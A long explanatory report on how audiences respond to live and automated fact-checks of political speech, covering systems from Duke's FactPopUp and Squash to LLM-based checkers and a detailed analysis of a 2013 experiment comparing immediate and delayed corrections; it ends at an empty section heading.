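# How audiences respond to live automated corrections of political speech

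## What live automated corrections are and how their effects are measured

A live automated correction is a short fact-check that software selects or writes, and that viewers see while a politician is still speaking or within moments of the claim. It grew out of political fact-checking, a branch of journalism in which reporters compare a public statement with the evidence and publish a rating of its accuracy. This often takes reporters hours or days, but programs that transcribe speech and search the web can now do a version of it in about a minute. Researchers want to know how these corrections affect viewers' beliefs, their opinion of the politician and their trust in the corrector.

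On 19 October 2016, more than 380 people watched a presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump using an experimental browser extension called FactPopUp. When a candidate made a claim that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already examined, a small box could open over the livestream with a verdict, a short rating of the claim as true, false or somewhere in between. Adair (2016) counted 29 of these boxes that evening in *Lessons from our first experiment with pop-up fact-checking*.

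### Live, automated, or both

A correction counts as automated only when software selects or writes it, whether or not a person then approves it. FactPopUp's corrections were live but not automated, because a PolitiFact editor, Aaron Sharockman, tweeted links to fact-checks the site had already published, and the extension only displayed the tweets.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact works closer to that border. Its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes how it covered the first televised debate of the 2024 election, between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. AI tools produce a transcript and instantly flag claims that a politician may have made before. A team of four to ten fact-checkers then looks into the claims, and at least two editors decide what to publish. During the campaign, the team built up a 22,785-word document of earlier claims and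 verdicts, because politicians often repeat themselves and most live verdicts reuse earlier ones. The team published more than 20 posts during the debate. The coverage is live, but humans still choose the claims and write the verdicts. PolitiFact's *Live fact-check* (2026) announced similar real-time coverage, by its own staff and a local television station, of a Massachusetts Senate primary debate in August 2026.

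Automated corrections need not be live. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, present RealTiCheck, which combines large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with web search. They compared its verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than 24 hours old. Checking a claim within a day is fast for journalism but far too slow for a debate. Community Notes are short corrections that users of the social network X write and rate. X also lets outside developers build AI systems that write these notes, and Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, evaluated AI-written notes on the platform itself. The notes correct posts, which stay on the page, so a correction can be added later.

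At least one commercial service is now both live and automated. Verum Signal's *Live press conferences, claim by claim* describes software that transcribes a press conference as it happens, recognises the listed officials when they speak, extracts their checkable claims and compares each with independent sources. The company says the software then gives a verdict, such as "supported", "overstated" or "not verifiable", "usually in under a minute".

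Even a live correction may miss most of the audience. Just under 48 million people watched the televised debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in June 2024. CNN's moderators did not correct the candidates during the debate, and the channel broadcast its own fact-check more than an hour after it ended. Some journalists checked claims online throughout, but viewers had to follow a second screen to see these checks, according to ABC News' *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate*.

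### What researchers measure

The most direct outcome to measure is belief accuracy, or how closely a person's factual beliefs match the best available evidence. Researchers usually ask people to rate how far they believe a claim, show them a correction and ask again. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved a slider before and after reading an AI-generated answer, which showed the size and direction of the change. Participants also had to mark whether the AI had called the claim true or false. This helps distinguish people who moved the wrong way because they misread the verdict from people who resisted the correction.

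The measured effect of a correction also depends on when people are asked about the claim. The first experiment in *Processing political misinformation*, on statements that Trump made in 2015, took the second rating either immediately or a week later. *Correcting campaign misinformation*, a study of the 2017 British general election, interviewed the same people twice and found that a fact-check reduced belief in an incorrect campaign claim only in the short term. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for cases where people remember that a claim was retracted but still rely on it in later judgments.

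A fact-check should change belief in true claims as well as false ones. Discernment is how well a person tells the two apart. Suppose a viewer's average belief rating is 60 out of 100 for true claims and 40 for false ones, a difference of 20. After an evening of corrections, the ratings are 40 and 25. The viewer believes the false claims less, but the difference has shrunk to 15 because belief in the true claims fell more. In the British experiment *Would I lie to you?*, by contrast, discernment improved. Participants believed facts and myths about equally at first, and after the fact-checks they believed the facts much more and the myths much less, even when the politician was from their own side.

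Discernment is a greater concern with automated checkers because software makes mistakes and skips claims. If it flags an accurate statement as false, belief in that statement may fall (the tainted truth effect). If it flags some false claims and misses others, people may assume the unflagged claims are accurate (the implied truth effect). *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines. One result was that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

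Studies also measure opinion of the speaker and vote intention, which often don't change when beliefs do. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) summarises an earlier American experiment in which fact-checks changed what people believed about Trump's statements, whether or not they supported him, but not their feelings towards him or their voting intentions. A voter can accept that a candidate got the crime figures wrong and still prefer that candidate's policies. Aird and colleagues also suspected that the experiment's design had affected the result, because it paired every correction with a confirmation of an accurate statement. Participants therefore saw a politician who was right half the time, and perhaps had little reason to think worse of him.

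Damage to a politician's reputation can also outlast belief in the falsehood that caused it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment on fabricated videos of politicians in which fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations.

Sharing is a separate outcome from belief because people sometimes share stories they know are untrue. Some researchers only ask people what they intend to share. Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, instead built a simulated social media feed where 1,450 Republicans could interact with true and false political posts much as they would in real life.

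Trust in the corrector is probably the outcome that matters most for a service meant to run through a whole campaign. A viewer may accept one verdict but decide that the checker is biased against one party and ignore the next twenty. An experiment that shows each participant a single correction cannot detect this.

### How an experiment isolates the effect of a correction

People who read fact-checks tend to be well informed, but the fact-checks may not be the reason. *Estimating Fact-Checking's Effects* (2016) points out that politically engaged citizens may simply be more likely to visit fact-checking sites. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning who sees a correction, so that the groups differ, on average, in nothing else. When the study assigned fact-checks this way, people learned from them and came to view fact-checking more favourably.

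The control group is the people who do not get the correction. Carey et al. (2024) gave some members of a representative sample a fact-check of false claims by Kari Lake, a Republican who had narrowly lost the 2022 election for governor of Arizona, and gave the others a placebo article. The placebo matters because answering questions about an election can itself shift opinions a little, and both groups answer them.

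In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants checked headlines with chatbots of opposite political leanings. The 412 Americans in the first study had to use both chatbots, four headlines with each, while participants in the second study picked one and used it for all eight. Having everyone use both better shows how each chatbot affects its users, because the results don't depend on differences between the people who pick each one, though letting people choose is closer to how they would behave at home.

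An interaction effect is the difference between a correction's effects on two groups. Most questions about partisanship are about interactions, and answering them requires larger samples than measuring average effects, because each group's effect is estimated from only part of the data.

### Backfire and polarization

A backfire effect occurs when a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly than if they had not seen the correction. A polarizing correction widens the gap between political groups, in beliefs or in trust, even if the correction backfires in neither group. Writers on fact-checking often confuse the two. In a made-up example that helps distinguish them, researchers ask supporters of two parties, A and B, how strongly they believe a false claim that favours party B, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

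| Average belief in the false claim | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a correction | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Both fall, B by more | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Both fall, A by more | 10 | 65 | 55 |
| A falls, B rises | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| Both rise, A by more | 45 | 75 | 30 |

Suppose belief in a false claim starts at 30 points in party A and 70 in party B. A correction that lowers it to 20 and 40 makes both groups more accurate and halves the gap between them. A correction that lowers it to 10 and 65 also makes both groups more accurate, but it widens the gap, so it polarizes them without backfiring. In this second case, belief falls by 20 points in party A and 5 in party B. The 15-point difference between these effects is the interaction, and it equals the increase in the gap.

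At 20 and 75 the gap is also 55, but the correction has backfired among party B's supporters. The gap alone does not distinguish this result from the previous one, although a fact-checker would surely care about the difference. At 45 and 75 the correction has backfired among both groups, even though they have moved closer together. A finding that partisans responded differently therefore does not show whether anyone became less accurate.

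The change in the gap also depends on where each group starts. If a correction halves false belief in both groups, belief falls from 30 to 15 in one group and from 70 to 35 among Party B's supporters. The gap shrinks from 40 to 20 because the same proportional drop is larger in absolute terms for the group that started with more false belief.

### Why people might resist a correction, or accept it too easily

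The usual explanation for uneven responses is motivated reasoning. People want to reach the correct conclusion, but they may also want to reach a particular one. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review of the research, attributes backfire to cases where the desire for a particular conclusion is stronger. People find evidence more credible when it suits them, and they think of counterarguments when it doesn't. This theory explains how backfire could happen, but the experimental evidence on how often it does is disputed.

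Source credibility is how expert and fair the audience thinks the corrector is. A viewer who thinks a broadcaster is knowledgeable but partisan may dismiss its corrections of one party and welcome its corrections of the other, which could increase polarization.

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is objective and accurate because it is a machine. The Debrief, a news site, describes research in which a label indicating machine involvement could trigger this shortcut and lead people to see AI-generated claims as more factual than they were. The shortcut could therefore make audiences less likely to suspect an automated fact-checker of partisan bias, whether or not the checker is accurate. The same article warns that AI labels may also undermine trust in legitimate material.

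### The missing experiment

The ideal test would randomly assign people watching a live political speech to see automated corrections or not, then compare the groups' beliefs, opinions and trust afterwards. No published experiment appears to have done this, partly for technical reasons. Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, worked on showing fact-checks on screen at Duke University, first with a system called FactPopUp and then with one called Squash. He told the Associated Press in 2024 that automated efforts had largely failed.

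*LiveFC* (2024) and FactPopUp come closest to a randomized audience test of live automated corrections. *LiveFC* ran an automated system on the live stream of a 2024 political debate and found that the system detected every claim that human fact-checkers had detected. It tested the quality of the checks without an audience. FactPopUp showed human verdicts to viewers during a live debate, but the viewers were volunteers who had installed the extension, so they were not randomly assigned to see the boxes.

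Wintersieck's experiment, described in an LSE blog, comes closest to showing corrections as they would appear on screen during a live broadcast. Its 321 participants watched an edited recording of a debate from the 2013 New Jersey governor's race, most of them with a fact-check in a banner at the bottom of the picture. The banner carried the name of Fox, MSNBC or PolitiFact, but the checks were not automated. The ChatGPT headline experiment used random assignment and a real AI checker, but its participants read text. Research on spoken misinformation outside politics is at an earlier stage. *Everything We Hear* (2024) explores how to alert podcast listeners to fact-checks without breaking their train of thought.

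The evidence therefore has to come from experiments that test one or two of these features at a time, and adding up their results is risky. Suppose a human-written banner lowers belief in a false claim by 15 points in one study, and an AI label weakens corrections by 3 points in another. The combined effect is 12 points only if the label matters as much during a debate as it does in an online survey. It may well matter more during a debate, because a survey participant can read the explanation twice, while a viewer has a few seconds before the next claim and may have little besides the label to go on. The viewer could also run out of time to read the correction at all, in which case the text experiments overstate the effect of a live one.

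## Duke University's on-screen fact-checks and the systems that followed

Soon after Bill Adair started PolitiFact in 2007, readers began asking for its verdicts to appear on live television. He made a PowerPoint slide showing a man watching a campaign advert as the Truth-O-Meter, PolitiFact's rating dial, appears on the screen and marks the advert as false. *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) describes the twelve years it took to get a version working. His team at the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, was unusually frank about what went wrong. Better software has since fixed some of the faults, but others, such as failing to make clear which sentence a verdict refers to, have little to do with software quality.

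### The 2016 browser test

Gautam Hathi, a student at the lab, built FactPopUp using the Chrome browser's notification feature. Its boxes opened over an NBC News livestream of the Clinton–Trump debate. They appeared quickly, partly because the PolitiFact editor was fast at finding old fact-checks and partly because the livestream ran slightly late, which gave him a head start. A broadcaster could create the same head start by delaying its own video.

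Most of Adair's lessons concerned the pop-up box. Chrome allowed about 80 characters per message, in small type. The message "Trump said Clinton would double taxes for Americans. False." used 59 of them, leaving almost no room for a reason. On Apple computers the box opened in the upper right corner, where it sometimes covered Clinton's face when NBC showed the candidates side by side. On PCs it opened in the lower right, where it blocked nobody and could stay up a little longer. Two testers wanted the pop-ups synchronised with a recording so they could go back to them. Adair reported no measure of what the viewers learned or believed.

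### Squash, step by step

FactPopUp still needed an editor to notice each claim and find the old fact-check. In Squash, which the lab developed over about four years, software did both jobs:

1. Squash sent short clips of audio to Google Cloud, which turned them into text.
2. ClaimBuster, an algorithm from the University of Texas at Arlington, picked out the sentences that looked like factual claims.
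3. A search engine compared those sentences with a database of published fact-checks.
4. If the search engine found a match, a summary of the old fact-check popped up on the screen.

ClaimBuster scores every sentence from 0 to 1 to predict how likely a fact-checker is to want to examine it. Its developers trained it on transcripts of American presidential debates from 1960 to 2012, in which students and other volunteers had marked the checkable sentences. Squash used it to filter out greetings, jokes and opinions and so save computing time.

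The database relied on ClaimReview, a tagging system that Duke created with Google, its sister company Jigsaw and Schema.org, which sets common formats for data on web pages. Fact-checkers use the tags to record each claim and who made it, so that a program can search thousands of articles from different publishers. The lab also gave the search engine a large list of synonyms, because politicians rarely repeat themselves word for word.

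To check a statement, Squash could only search for a similar one that a journalist had already fact-checked, so it could not make up a verdict of its own. But its results depended entirely on the transcript, the search and the size of the archive.

### Wrong matches and long silences

At the Democratic convention in August 2020, Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, spoke of a "powerful storm that swept through Iowa", and Google Cloud's transcript of the phrase began with "Armpit sweat". Political events are hard for transcription software because the sound quality varies and candidates sometimes shout over each other.

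Squash also matched some statements to unrelated fact-checks. In an early test, Trump said something about men walking on the moon, and Squash brought up a Washington Post fact-check about how long it takes to get a permit to build a road. Both texts contained the word "years", and the team suspected that the search often gave too much weight to a single word or number.

The Duke Reporters' Lab published one set of figures, in its *Squash report card* (2020). During Trump's State of the Union address on 4 February 2020, Squash displayed 14 relevant fact-checks, up from six the year before, and 20 irrelevant ones. Only 41% of the pop-ups were therefore relevant to what the president had just said, and even a relevant fact-check might not match his exact claim.

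The lab responded by putting a person back into the process. Its lead technologist, Guess, built a tool called Gardener that let an editor choose the best of the possible matches or reject them all. He also tried matching by subject, so that Squash would compare a claim about guns only with fact-checks about guns. This required subject tags on thousands of old articles, so he made a phone game to get people to add them. He found the approach promising but never got to try it at scale.

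The lab already had some evidence that fact-checkers lose patience with unfiltered output. *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) describes daily emails that sent journalists the 50 statements with the highest ClaimBuster scores from CNN transcripts and Twitter. The emails led to 11 national fact-checks between January and August 2018, more than half of them in the first several weeks. PolitiFact's editor said that about three-quarters of a typical email did not interest her. Recipients began to skim or skip the emails, much as people stop noticing banner ads. Viewers might well ignore pop-ups that are usually irrelevant, and they have less reason than professional fact-checkers to keep looking.

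Having an editor remove bad matches doesn't supply the missing ones. Rejecting all 20 irrelevant matches in February 2020 would have left 14 pop-ups in a speech of well over an hour. A later test, on a news conference by President Biden, produced only two matches in more than an hour. Adair wrote that the program was working properly but fact-checkers had not published enough for it to find. The team estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, across many topics. It therefore did best at presidential debates and party conventions, and the lab could not use it for state and local events.

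### What confused viewers

In 2018, before Squash was ready, the lab ran what it called the red couch experiments, in which 16 people watched State of the Union speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump with fact-checks on the screen. Adair (2019), in *Beyond the Red Couch*, reported that participants loved the idea but often found the display confusing. Some did not understand ratings such as true or false. Others assumed that a statement without a fact-check must be true, which is the implied truth effect. This is a serious problem for a system like Squash, because the absence of a pop-up usually meant only that the archive had no matching fact-check.

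Sixteen people are too few to show how common either mistake is, and a larger test overturned at least one result from the sessions. The participants had seemed to dislike ratings, but Jessica Mahone, a social scientist at the lab, doubted this because most research points the other way. She planned an online experiment in which a third of the participants would see a summary with PolitiFact's "true" icon, a third a summary with the plain word, and a third the summary alone. *Pop-up fact-checking moves online* (Mahone, 2020) reports that users do want ratings, based on the lab's large ratings experiment with 1,500 participants. The planned outcome was people's interest in using such a tool, so the result leaves open whether ratings make viewers better informed.

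Mahone's team also interviewed eight people, talked to others in coffee shops and collected 100 survey responses. People kept asking for more than would fit in the space available on a television screen, a strip of 1,740 by 90 pixels, or about a twelfth of the height of a high-definition picture. Most often they asked for the full article. Some wanted to pause the video, and some wanted to know whether several fact-checkers had examined the claim and agreed. Several fact-checkers would often not have examined the same claim. Arya and colleagues cite a study in which PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, overlapped on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022.

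The lab gave up on the television strip and designed a web page instead. About three-quarters of respondents found a display beneath the video less disruptive than one beside it. They also disliked having to click to find out who had published a fact-check and which statement had triggered it.

Much of the confusion came from the word "related". Squash showed an old fact-check of a similar statement, sometimes an identical one, and the team could never guarantee that the two were the same. It labelled each pop-up "Related fact-check", and Mahone found that viewers needed constant reminders of what this meant, such as a small explanation that opened when they moved the cursor over the label. One case worried her in particular. A politician might say something true that resembles an older false claim, and the viewer would then see "False" next to an accurate statement. The lab did not test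 how people would react. (A later section covers what wrong verdicts do to audiences.)

Debates made it harder to tell whose claim was being rated. When two candidates traded claims about immigration, a "False" rating could apply to either, and the camera might have moved from the speaker to the opponent by the time it appeared. The summaries were often long, so Guess kept them on the screen for 15 seconds. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a candidate says nearly 40 words in that time, and Adair found that the candidates might have made two more factual claims before the rating disappeared. A shorter display would reduce the overlap but would not give slow readers time to finish the summary.

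All of these tests measured comprehension or preference, and the participants may have been friendlier to fact-checking than the public is. The interviews started with users of FactStream, the lab's own fact-checking app. One survey respondent wanted to be able to switch the display off because "none of the fact-checkers are credible". The reactions of viewers like him matter most for polarization, and the lab had only begun to think about how to reach them.

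### The North Carolina trial

Adair told the Associated Press in 2024, in the article carried by ABC News, that Duke had tested on-screen fact-checks on television once, at a North Carolina station in 2020. He gave no results, and none appear to have been published since, so what would have been the most relevant test for this subject adds nothing to what is known about viewers. His long 2021 account of Squash does not mention the trial, so it is unclear whether the station used Squash, Gardener or an editor working by hand.

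The networks never adopted the idea. In 2019 Adair said they were interested but wanted to see a more developed product. Five years later he had seen little interest in anything similar for the 2024 election. He also thought it very hard for broadcasters to correct speakers on air without disrupting the discussion.

### Full Fact prepares its own archive

The British organisation Full Fact has a better way to handle claims that the archive doesn't cover. Before each event, its staff write down the claims they expect to hear, with a verdict and sources for each. During a debate, one person enters each checkable claim in a new row of a second shared document, and several fact-checkers work through the rows at the same time.

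People can also check a claim that no archive contains. When Liz Truss said in 2022 that she was the first British prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school (a state school that does not select pupils by ability), a fact-checker started contacting the old schools of former prime ministers. Theresa May turned out to have attended a comprehensive too. More often, a team can judge a new claim quickly because someone knows which official dataset to open.

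Preparing for live checks takes staff time that Full Fact doesn't always have. It covered nine debates and other television events during the 2024 campaign, and most weeks it checks Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in Parliament. It publishes its live checks mainly as social media posts and in live blogs. This avoids Duke's problem of fitting text onto the picture, but viewers have to look at another screen. Full Fact gives no figures for the delay or accuracy of its checks and has not reported testing the posts on viewers.

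*What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) describes a tool that Full Fact developed with Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, to find official statistics relevant to a claim. Chequeado had used the prototype internally on presidential speeches. Unlike software that only looks for repeats, the tool could help with a claim that nobody had checked before, if a suitable number existed.

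### Systems that write new checks

A large language model can write search queries about what a politician has just said, read the results and compose a verdict. It doesn't need an existing fact-check, which removes the main reason Squash sometimes displayed nothing and, in principle, the confusion over "related" claims.

In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) describe a system of this kind, which they built at the university where Li's team had developed ClaimBuster. It plans its searches, summarises what it finds, searches again if the evidence is thin and then chooses a verdict. It reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a standard collection of real-world claims, and beat earlier systems that used far larger models. Its model has only about four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it takes little computing power to run. This matters for live use, where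 dozens of claims may need checking at once.

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) left an AI agent running overnight to check 82 photographs from X. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition came out in June 2005. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, considered the checks far better than almost anyone could do by hand, although he still wants a person to validate them. Many of the checks drew on older fact-checks, so those remain useful. The agent had all night to check a fixed set of images, whereas in a live debate it would have to check new claims as they were made.

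LiveFC (2024) applied the same idea to live audio. The software transcribes the stream and identifies who is speaking by analysing the last five seconds of audio every half second and comparing the voice with earlier ones. A language model rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own, because words like "it" and "they" are of little use in a search. Another model selects the sentences worth checking. The language model then breaks each selected claim into questions, and the system searches Google, Bing, Wikipedia and other sources for answers. A smaller model compares the claim with each piece of evidence separately, and the majority result determines whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted".

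LiveFC checks a paraphrase of what the speaker said, and a careless paraphrase could turn a defensible remark into a false one. Squash had a related problem because it checked a similar claim that someone had made before. LiveFC also had no verdict for partly true claims, which are common in politics, though its developers planned to add one.

*LiveFC* reports a weighted F1 score of 87% against PolitiFact's verdicts on 30 claims from the first Biden–Trump debate of 2024. An F1 score combines precision (the share of claims given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of claims deserving a label that receive it). A score of 87% here means roughly four wrong verdicts out of 30. The system did worse on the developers' own benchmark, where it got 28 of 38 test claims right. Labelling every claim as true would have got 26 right but caught no false claims.

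The benchmark may be the better guide to most of what viewers would see, because PolitiFact probably picked its 30 claims for their prominence, and prominent claims usually have plenty of evidence online. LiveFC found 691 claims in the debate. If the other 661 were as hard to check as those in the benchmark, about 170 of the verdicts on them would be wrong. Three people with a background in automated fact-checking rated the evidence for 20 of the debate claims, averaging 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.5 for completeness. The developers intended the tool for journalists. Tjekdet, a Danish fact-checking organisation, tried it during the European Parliament election of June 2024, and it helped the staff catch important claims they would otherwise have missed.

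RealTiCheck (2026) is slower, but it reveals more about how evidence is turned into a verdict. It found that restricting the evidence to relevant documents improved the system's score by 14.7%, and that also restricting it to mainstream news brought the improvement to 19.1%. A majority vote often gave worse results than a fixed threshold, which is the share of the evidence that must support a claim before the system calls it supported. If two out of five articles support a claim, the verdict is "supported" with a threshold of 25% but not with one of 75%.

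At the 75% threshold, Arya and colleagues measured a precision of 0.88 for the "supported" label, meaning the label was correct 88% of the time the system applied it. The 25% threshold gave the better balance between precision and recall, with an F1 score of 0.83. A cautious editor might prefer the higher threshold, but on a live screen it would withhold the label from more true claims, and viewers may read "not supported" as "false".

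The seven professionals in that study did not always agree, and the F1 score rose to 0.87 on the claims where they were unanimous. Some of the system's apparent errors are therefore verdicts that another fact-checker might have agreed with, and no system can agree with every member of a divided panel. The study compared verdicts but did not show them to an audience.

### The 2026 midterm elections

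During the 2026 American midterms, people and software fact-checked the same debates. In September, PolitiFact's fact-checkers covered the Republican Party's convention in Dallas live with PBS News. In October, they worked with the local station WMTW to check the U.S. Senate debate in Maine between Susan Collins and Troy Jackson in real time, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of PolitiFact's reporting.

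Verum Signal, the company with the automated service for press conferences, covered the same Maine debate and extracted 63 claims from it. Verum Signal's *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026) lists 25 debates in 12 states between 30 September and 28 October, with 1,212 rated claims and 3,847 cited sources, about three per claim. The company covered most of the debates as they aired and a few afterwards from recordings. The list includes the races for Arizona's secretary of state and a congressional district in Maine. Squash could not have covered these races because hardly anyone had published fact-checks of the candidates.

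It is hard to tell how accurate the ratings were. The company changed 43 of them (3.5%) after review. The true error rate is probably at least that high, because the company reviewed only flagged ratings and nobody outside it appears to have checked the rest. Comparing its verdicts on the Maine debate with PolitiFact's would be a simple first test. The company also rechecks the speakers' names after every debate, which suggests that software still sometimes attributes a claim to the wrong candidate.

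When a rating changes, Verum Signal attaches a public note to the claim. This is good practice for a permanent record, but it does less for someone who read the original rating during the debate and has no reason to return to the page.

The company's layout does show which sentence each verdict applies to. In its sample for press conferences, each entry gives the speaker, the quoted words, the time, the rating, a one-line explanation and the sources. All this fits because the entries appear on a separate web page, not over the broadcast.

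### Delay and screen space

No developer has published a full set of delays between the end of a spoken claim and the moment a viewer can read the verdict. The delays developers have described range from seconds to hours.

| System | Delay | Evidence of accuracy | Tests with viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactPopUp (2016) | Near real time; depended on the editor | Human verdicts; no figures | Informal feedback from volunteers |
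| Squash (to 2021) | Seconds | 14 of 34 pop-ups relevant in one speech, before Gardener | Preferences and comprehension |
| Full Fact (2024 election) | "Almost in real time" | Human verdicts; no figures | None reported |
| LiveFC (2024) | "Within seconds" | F1 of 87% on 30 debate claims; 28 of 38 benchmark claims right | None; pilot with Danish fact-checkers |
| RealTiCheck (2026) | Built for decisions within hours | F1 of 0.83 on claims under a day old | None; compared with seven fact-checkers |
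| Verum Signal (2026) | Usually under a minute, for press conferences | 43 of 1,212 debate ratings changed after review | None reported |

Verum Signal found 80 claims in the New York governor's debate. If that debate lasted an hour, a new claim came every 45 seconds on average, so a verdict that took a minute would have appeared after the next claim. Squash's viewers had the same difficulty, even though that system was much faster. The next section discusses whether a delay of this length changes what people believe.

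Squash had too few fact-checks to show, but its successors produce far more than a broadcast can fit on screen, and faster software would not change that. LiveFC's 691 claims came from a 90-minute debate, or about one every eight seconds. Showing each verdict for 15 seconds, as Squash did, would take almost three hours. A broadcaster could show only the 30 claims that PolitiFact chose, which would take seven and a half minutes. Viewers would then see no verdict on more than 600 others, and some of the people on Duke's red couch assumed that a statement with no verdict was true.

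## Correcting at once or after a delay: the 2013 health-records experiment

A correction that appears after the politician has moved on is harder to follow, but it may be no less persuasive, because one attached directly to the claim could provoke more resistance. Garrett and Weeks compared immediate and delayed corrections in *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions* (2013). Immediate correction worked better on average, but it most helped people already inclined to reject the falsehood.

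The experiment used written text because the tools of the time worked on web pages. One of them, a browser plug-in called Dispute Finder, compared each page with a database of known falsehoods and highlighted the matches. Its designers assumed that the best moment to correct a false claim was when the reader first saw it.

### How the experiment worked

In May 2011, Garrett and Weeks recruited 574 Americans through an online survey panel. They chose electronic health records as the topic, partly because the records had received only modest news coverage. Participants rated their attitude to the records from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), and the average was 4.8. They then read an accurate article about the records.

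Next they read a false message of 367 words, supposedly copied from a popular political blog. It claimed, among other things, that employers, insurers and government officials had unrestricted access to people's health information. What else they saw depended on their group:

- The control group (201 people) read the post with no correction.
- The delayed group (191 people) read the post, spent three minutes counting the differences between pairs of pictures, and then read a 378-word correction under the name of FactCheck.org, a non-partisan American fact-checking service. The picture task was a distractor, meant to clear the post from their working memory.
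- The immediate group (182 people) saw a notice that a fact-checking service had found errors in the post. Red italics and square brackets marked each false statement, and the same 378-word correction stood at the bottom of the page.

Everyone then rated how easily each of seven groups could access the records. According to the correction, doctors and medical staff had easy access and the other five groups did not. Each answer earned 1 to 7 points for accuracy, so total scores could range from 7 to 49, with a midpoint of 28.

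The control group averaged about 26, slightly on the inaccurate side. Delayed correction raised the average by 3.3 points and immediate correction by 5.2. The 1.9-point difference between them was statistically significant but modest, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores).

### Supporters gained more than opponents

The false post suited people who disliked electronic records, since it gave them a reason to fear for their privacy. Garrett and Weeks therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that here predicts a person's accuracy from the type of correction and their earlier attitude. The model gives these gains over no correction:

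- Immediate correction: 5.24 + 1.07 × (attitude − 4.8)
- Delayed correction: 3.50 + 0.03 × (attitude − 4.8)

A strong opponent has an attitude of 1, which is 3.8 below the average, so immediate correction should raise their score by 5.24 − 4.07, or about 1.2 points. A strong supporter, at 7, is 2.2 above the average and should gain 5.24 + 2.35, or about 7.6 points. With delayed correction, attitude makes almost no difference, and the two gain about 3.4 and 3.6 points. The following totals add these gains to the scores the model predicts without a correction.

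| Predicted accuracy (7 to 49) | No correction | Delayed | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent (attitude 1) | 22.2 | 25.5 | 23.3 |
| Strong supporter (attitude 7) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 35.7 |
| Gap, calculated before rounding | 5.9 | 6.1 | 12.4 |

The supporter and the opponent both end up more accurate with an immediate correction than with none, but the gap between them doubles, so the model predicts polarization without backfire. Compared with an immediate correction, a delayed one helps the supporter less and the opponent more, and it leaves the gap almost the same as with no correction. On these figures, delay works better for anyone whose attitude is below about 3.1.

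The predictions for strong opponents are uncertain, though. An attitude of 1 is more than two standard deviations below the average, so few participants can have held it, and their predicted scores depend on the model's assumption of a straight line. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range of −3 to +5 points for their gain from immediate correction, and about −1 to +8 for delayed correction. The data are therefore compatible with a small backfire among the most hostile readers, and also with no difference between the two corrections. Garrett and Weeks showed that the benefit of immediate correction rises with support for the records, but they compared each correction with the control group and reported no direct test of whether opponents' beliefs were less accurate after immediate correction than after delayed correction.

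The gap between parties may widen less than the gap between opponents and supporters. Democrats rated the records 5.2 on average and Republicans 4.4. If only that 0.8-point difference in attitude mattered, immediate correction would widen the gap between the parties by only about 0.9 points (0.8 × 1.07). On a topic that divides the parties more sharply, such as immigration or whether an election was stolen, the same pattern could widen the gap much more.

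### Counterarguing and distrust

Garrett and Weeks tested two explanations for the uneven gains. The first was that a correction placed beside a claim feels like a confrontation, so people who like the claim think up more arguments against the correction. To measure this, they asked participants to list what they had learned about electronic records and rate how they felt about each item, then counted the negative ones. Both corrections reduced the number of negative items, the delayed one by 0.47 and the immediate one by 0.72, but the difference between them was not significant. Opponents reacted much as supporters did.

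This counts against the explanation, but the measure was indirect, because a reader could think "FactCheck.org always defends the government" without listing it as something learned about health records.

That thought would fit the other explanation better, that seeing a claim and its correction together forces people to decide which to trust, and they tend to trust the one that suits them. Participants rated the correction on three questions, for a total between 3 and 21. In the regression, a strong opponent's estimated rating is about 10.7 after a delayed correction and 9.3 after an immediate one, while a strong supporter's rises from 15.8 to 17.9. Here the study did compare the two corrections directly, and attitude affected ratings significantly more when the correction was immediate.

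In a mediation test, attitude affected accuracy through trust in the correction, whether the correction was immediate or delayed. This indirect effect was probably larger for immediate correction (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.97) than for delayed correction (0.42 to 1.35), but the intervals overlap.

Distrust is the better supported of the two explanations, but the test can't show that participants distrusted the correction before they rejected it. They rated the correction after answering the questions about access. For one of the three trust questions, they rated how successfully the article had discredited the claim about limitless access, which is close to reporting whether they had stopped believing it. Someone who rejected the correction for any reason would probably give it a low rating.

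Other research does connect trust with the effect of a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies and found that corrections worked better when they fitted the audience's worldview. Garrett and Weeks suggested letting users choose which fact-checkers a tool relies on, reasoning that experts with different politics often agree about the facts.

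### How far this is from a live speech

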